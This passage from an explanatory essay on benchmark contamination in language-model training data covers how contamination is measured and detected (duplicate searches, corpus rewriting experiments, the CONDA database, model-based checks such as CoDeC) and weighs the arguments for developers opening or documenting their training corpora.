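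They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Standard decontamination would have missed nearly all of these duplicates. GPT-3's rule of 13 shared words removes 6.09% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.10% of the MBPP ones. Combining all the methods they tried removes 10.87% for Codeforces and 0.57% for MBPP.

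Their definition of a duplicate is broad and includes any text that poses a more general version of the task or supplies the key idea. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is another function that does the same. Many programming tutorials contain such a function, and it would be odd to call all of them leaks.

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on duplicates of half of a benchmark (the "seen" items) and tested it on both halves. They used MBPP, the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories such as murder mysteries. The table gives accuracy in percent. For MuSR and ZebraLogic, the same-meaning columns show results for one of several rewriting methods.

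| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies, seen | Exact copies, unseen | Same meaning, seen | Same meaning, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

The MuSR row doesn't fit the inflation formula. With exact copies of half the items in the training data, *c*(*b* − *a*) is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3 points, but the scores on both halves rose by more than 20 points. Comparing contaminated with clean items would miss nearly all of that rise, because training on some items also raised the score on the others.

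Whether such a gain counts as inflation depends on what the model learned. Spiesberger and colleagues call it shallow generalisation, meaning that it extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to similar benchmarks. Their evidence that it doesn't extend to similar benchmarks is weak. On MuSR's comparison benchmark, Olmo 3 scored 28%, against about 24% for guessing, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. Training on same-meaning duplicates of MBPP problems also raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks a lot like getting better at programming. The training examples also included reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which probably taught Olmo 3 something about how to approach the tasks.

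Spiesberger and colleagues also tried what they consider a realistic dose, four same-meaning duplicates of each seen item per 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on unseen MuSR items was 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training, in Olmo 3 and in two Qwen models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. In Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the cleanly trained model got worse. They took the dose from MBPP and found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, so it is not a natural rate for MuSR.

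Exact-match counts can therefore mislead in both directions. COPA scores may not be inflated despite WIMBD's 100% count, and training data with a count near zero can still contain plenty of text that helps a model with the test. Low counts are the bigger worry for anyone who relies on them to declare a benchmark clean. Searching for exact copies is still worthwhile. Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test split in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, and the model's developers have since removed those copies.

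### From counting to intervention

Elazar went from counting what is in a corpus, with WIMBD, to changing it in *Rewriting History*, written with Nadkarni and colleagues. The paper sets out a general procedure, which they used in the experiment on facts such as the capital of France. They choose test items on which the model shows some behaviour, look for the documents that might be responsible (for example with WIMBD's search tool), edit or replace them, and repeat that part of the training with the changed text. Retraining on unchanged text also gives slightly different results, because of noise from spreading the work over many processors, so they repeated each run three or five times.

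They tested three hypotheses on OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The first concerned facts and the documents that mention both of their terms. Besides removing such documents, they moved some earlier in training, and the model then learned some of the facts sooner. The second was that gender bias comes from how often pronouns appear alongside occupations. Swapping "he" and "she" in documents that mention the relevant occupations reduced the bias in both models.

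The third hypothesis was that standard search methods can find the documents that led a model to answer exam questions correctly. For each MMLU question that the model had just learned, they searched for the question and its correct answer, then replaced the 1,000 best matches. Accuracy on these questions fell from 89.8% to 76.0% in the smaller model and from 84.8% to 46.8% in the larger one.

The MMLU experiment comes close to testing contamination, although contamination was not among the hypotheses. If the training text contained a copy of a question, the search would probably have ranked it near the top, and it would have been removed along with ordinary documents on the same subject. Some of the fall in accuracy could therefore come from the removal of these copies, but the design cannot separate that from the loss of knowledge. To test premise 3 this way, someone would have to replace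 only the copies of the test items. They would also have to look beyond the early stages of training that Nadkarni and colleagues studied, since the BERT experiments suggest that the timing of a leak affects how much a model gains from it.

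## Open training data and the 2024 CONDA workshop

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues could rewrite a model's training text because AI2 publishes it. Most developers do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot search it to find out whether a model has seen a benchmark's test items. Researchers have tried to work around this by pooling the available evidence in a public database and by developing statistical checks that need only the model.

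### The CONDA database

The 1st Workshop on Data Contamination (CONDA) took place in Bangkok on 16 August 2024, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Its seven organisers included Elazar and his doctoral supervisor, Yoav Goldberg. The organisers wrote that there was "no agreed upon definition or standard methodology" for keeping contaminated benchmarks out of reported results, and that the evidence was scattered across papers, blog posts and social media.

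They therefore set up a public database. Contributors propose an entry as a pull request, a suggested change that others can discuss before the organisers accept it. Each entry names a benchmark and a corpus or model, and gives the percentage of each split that the contributor found to be contaminated. The organisers also asked for evidence that benchmarks were clean.

*Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) describes the database as of 23 June 2024, when it had 566 entries from 23 contributors, covering 91 datasets and 42 "contaminated sources", meaning corpora or models. The abstract mistakenly calls the 91 datasets sources, and the reported 432 contamination events and 144 findings of no contamination add up to 576, ten more than the stated total.

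CONDA counts any figure above 0% as a contamination event, whereas WIMBD's chart leaves out benchmarks that stay below 5% in all four corpora. Under CONDA's rule, the three COPA items in C4 would count as an event, as would all 500 in RedPajama. The database records the percentages, so users can apply their own cut-off, but the report's summary lists omit the percentages.

Whether a benchmark is judged contaminated can also depend on the search method. Sainz and colleagues list HumanEval as contaminated in The Pile, where WIMBD's exact-match search found none of it. The entry probably comes from another contributor, because the same list includes MBPP, which WIMBD did not test. Sainz and colleagues warn that the entries are hard to compare and ask users to look at how each contributor gathered the evidence.

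Much of the evidence about corpora seems to come from a single study, WIMBD. OSainz (2024), in *Add data from WIMBD paper*, submitted its results for 43 datasets in four corpora. The report's summary of contaminated corpora lists 137 corpus-benchmark pairs, 120 of which also appear in that submission. WIMBD may account for up to 88% of the list, though a match does not prove where an entry came from, as HumanEval shows.

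That submission also lists the RedPajama results under the wrong version. WIMBD searched the first RedPajama, released in April 2023, but the database has the results under RedPajama-Data-V2, a later corpus made only from web crawls. If the copies of COPA and RTE came from GitHub, the second version may contain few of them.

Most of the evidence about models concerns closed ones. The report counts 24 contaminated test sets for GPT-3, 17 for Google's GLaM and 16 for GPT-4. Some of this evidence comes from technical reports by the developers, who searched their own private training data. Outsiders cannot repeat those searches with a different matching rule.

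### Checks that use only the model

Sainz and colleagues divide methods for finding contamination into data-based checks, which search the training corpus, and model-based checks, which infer contamination from the model's outputs or probabilities, for example by asking the model to complete a test question word for word. If model-based checks were reliable, premise 4 would be false and the case for opening corpora would be much weaker.

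In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), Zarzecki and colleagues tested three model-based checks on 25 models, most of them with at least partly known training data. Only 201 of the 335 results (60%) were correct.

One of the three, LLM Dataset Inference, compares the suspect text with similar text that the model was certainly not trained on. If the model predicts the suspect text better, the method classifies that text as training data. Zarzecki and colleagues tested this on three sizes of OLMo 2, whose training data included the training split of GSM8K but neither split of MMLU or DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. For all three sizes, the method classified every training split as trained on and every test split as not trained on. It was right in 12 of 18 cases, but always answering "not trained on" would have been right in 15.

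Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the method was detecting differences between the splits. A benchmark's training and test questions can differ in difficulty or style, and a model may find one set more predictable without having seen either. This also makes their results for company models hard to use. They infer that Google's Gemma 3 was probably not trained on GSM8K's training split, because it was the only model family the method did not flag there. This is weak evidence, since the method flagged every training split in OLMo 2.

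Another of the three, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, avoids needing unseen text by generating imitations of the suspect text. The imitations have to be very good, which requires a generator trained on a lot of text. With samples of 2,000 items from Common Crawl, a classifier could rank real passages above imitations 88% of the time from the text alone. When Zarzecki and colleagues used imitations from a generator trained on far more text, that rate fell to about 55%, close to chance, and the method's correct results across four text sources rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. The idea is therefore sound enough, but it needs much more text than most benchmarks provide.

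The third method, Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC), has the best published results. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, measure how predictable an item is to the model, first alone and then after another item from the same dataset. Suppose the item is the question about Mira's hens. If the model has never seen the benchmark, another question from it shows the style and usually makes the hens question more predictable. If the model has memorised the benchmark, the extra question adds little and can disrupt its recall. For each item *x*, they calculate

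Δ(*x*) = log-probability of *x* with context − log-probability of *x* alone

where both terms are averages over the item's tokens. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which Δ(*x*) is negative.

Zawalski and colleagues tested this on 13 models with public training data. A randomly chosen training dataset scored higher than a randomly chosen unseen one 99.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the best of three older methods. Further training on a dataset also raised its score above 90%, so the score responds to exposure.

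In the audit by Zarzecki and colleagues, however, CoDeC was right in only 9 of the 18 OLMo 2 cases. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Zawalski and colleagues mostly tested whether CoDeC could separate text such as the arXiv papers in The Pile from benchmarks and news published later. Zarzecki and colleagues tested whether it could separate two splits of the same benchmark, which tend to get nearly the same score. Zawalski and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they trained a Pythia model on part of MMLU and the score also rose for MMLU questions that the model had not seen. They write that high scores "do not prove that a dataset was in the training corpus".

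This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know whether a test split leaked, because developers often train openly on the training split. But it may be an advantage for some purposes. In the MuSR experiment, training on half of the items also raised the score on the other half. A search for copies of those unseen items would have found nothing, while CoDeC might well have flagged contamination.

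### What a negative result means

A model-based check that finds nothing may simply be too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how much contamination a given check could detect. Let *e* be the difference between the check's average results for seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation for unseen items. With *m* items, the smallest contaminated share that the check will usually find is roughly

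α = 2.486 / (*e*√*m*)

Here "usually" means 80% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. For 500 items and a check with *e* = 0.5, α is about 22%. Detecting 5% contamination with the same check would require almost 9,900 items, far more than most benchmarks have.

These numbers are only a rough guide. When Shihab and colleagues tried the formula on nine cases that had passed their validity checks, it recommended the wrong sample size in all nine. Their more basic point, which does not depend on the formula, is that if a model behaves the same way on seen and unseen items, no test of its behaviour can tell them apart, however many items the test uses.

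Model-based checks also depend on open training data, because estimating *e* requires some items that the model has definitely seen and some that it definitely hasn't. Outsiders usually can't identify such items when a model's training data is secret. They can calibrate a check on Pythia or OLMo, whose training data is open, but they can't easily verify that it works as well on other models.

Premise 4 is still too strong. If a model recites dozens of obscure test questions word for word, outsiders can tell without the corpus that it has almost certainly trained on them. But they cannot establish from the model alone that a benchmark is clean. A corpus search is better at this, although it can miss paraphrases and does not show how much the score changed. Dieuwke Hupkes of Meta similarly warned in the abstract of an invited talk at CONDA that contamination is "far from trivial to assess"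 even with access to the corpus.

### The case for opening corpora

In the WIMBD paper, Elazar and colleagues complain that the developers of systems such as GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 disclose little about the sources, size and contents of their training data. They also concede that releasing the data would not be enough, since it is "unclear where to start" with corpora that large. They therefore ask for documentation designed for pretraining corpora. Earlier proposals for documenting datasets included questions that make little sense for a web crawl, such as who labelled each example.

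Elazar helped build Dolma, AI2's open corpus of three trillion tokens, and the team used early WIMBD results to improve it. The searches turned up junk among the most common word sequences and revealed a bug in the deduplication code. AI2 trained the first OLMo models on Dolma, and Elazar also co-authored that work.

He also co-authored two related AI2 projects. Paloma, a benchmark of how well models predict text from many sources, asks developers to remove training documents that share passages with its test data. Outsiders can check whether developers have done this only if they can see the training data. OLMoTrace takes a model's answer and shows where long passages of it appear word for word in the training text. A match does not prove that the model took its answer from that document, and an answer in new words may have no match.

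The best argument for openness is probably that it has already led to corrections, such as the removal of the ZebraLogic copies from Olmo 3's training data. Those copies were in the reinforcement learning data, so a search of the pretraining corpus would have missed them. Elazar's argument focuses on pretraining, but developers would have to publish the data from later stages too for others to find copies like these.

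In his July 2025 post commenting on an essay about open machine learning, Elazar wrote that the problems with open data should be studied and documented but should not be "a signal to shut down the whole operation". He addressed this to academia and the open-source community. Companies are harder to persuade because they bear more of the costs.

A company that publishes its training corpus also makes copyright suits easier to bring. According to Elazar and colleagues, the longest document in both The Pile and RedPajama is the *International Encyclopedia of the Social & Behavioral Sciences*, at 28 million tokens. It comes from Books3, a collection of copyrighted books that circulated online. When a group of authors sued Meta in 2023, they pointed out that Meta's paper on LLaMA named Books3 as part of the model's training data. The risk of such suits is a good explanation for secrecy, but it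 gives readers no reason to trust a benchmark score.

Companies also have commercial reasons not to publish their training data. Choosing and filtering the text takes a lot of work, and competitors could copy the result. This objection applies less to reporting which test items the corpus contains, because that would reveal little about the rest.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) mentions two such intermediate options. Andy Zhang and colleagues propose that developers publish either their training data or statistics on its overlap with test sets. Marc Marone and Benjamin Van Durme's Data Portraits are compact records that let outsiders check whether a passage is in a corpus without downloading the corpus. Either option would help with contamination, but outsiders would have to trust that the developer had used the full training data. With overlap statistics, they would also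 have to accept the developer's rule for what counts as a match.

Personal information is a harder problem, because the people affected did not choose to take part. Elazar and colleagues estimated that mC4-en, a web corpus of 2.7 trillion tokens, contained about 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. The phone number estimate is uncertain, since only 66 of the 100 matches they checked by hand were real, but the scale is clear. Even the much smaller RedPajama had an estimated 35.2 million email addresses.

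Keeping a corpus private doesn't remove this risk. Elazar and colleagues note that attackers have extracted personal details from trained models. But publication adds another risk. If someone takes down a web page with their phone number on it, downloaded copies of the corpus will still contain the number, and a search tool like WIMBD makes it easier to find. Developers could remove such details before release, or offer search without downloads. WIMBD's counting tools could help with removal, though its error rates suggest that automatic removal would also delete a lot of harmless text.

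### What developers disclose now

Islam and Zaman examined the documentation of 41 model releases from 17 families, up to August 2026. They scored each release on 24 yes-or-no criteria for what its developers had disclosed about pretraining. They used ChatGPT for a first pass and then checked every score themselves. The average score was 8.9 out of 24.

| Type of release | Number | Average score | Range |
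|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights only | 27 | 5.19 | 1–10 |
| Open source or reproducible | 14 | 16.07 | 14–18 |

Releases in the first row let anyone download the model but give limited access to its training data and code, while those in the second row provide much more of both. Some of the gap in scores results from the method, because access to data and code affects both how releases are grouped and how they are scored.

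Newer models do not generally disclose more. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose 6 times and stayed the same 7 times. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. Meta named the sources of Llama 1's training data and gave the proportion from each, but its reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 have no equivalent breakdown. Islam and Zaman do not show why, and the lawsuits are only one possible reason. OLMo's score rose from 15 to 17 with its second version and stayed there with its third.

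None of the 41 releases, including OLMo, met the criterion for reporting overlap between training and test data. The criterion gives no credit to developers who measure overlap for only some benchmarks. The failure matters less for OLMo because outsiders can search its training data and measure the overlap themselves. They can't do this for most of the 27 open-weight releases. The audit leaves out closed models, for which outsiders don't even have the weights.
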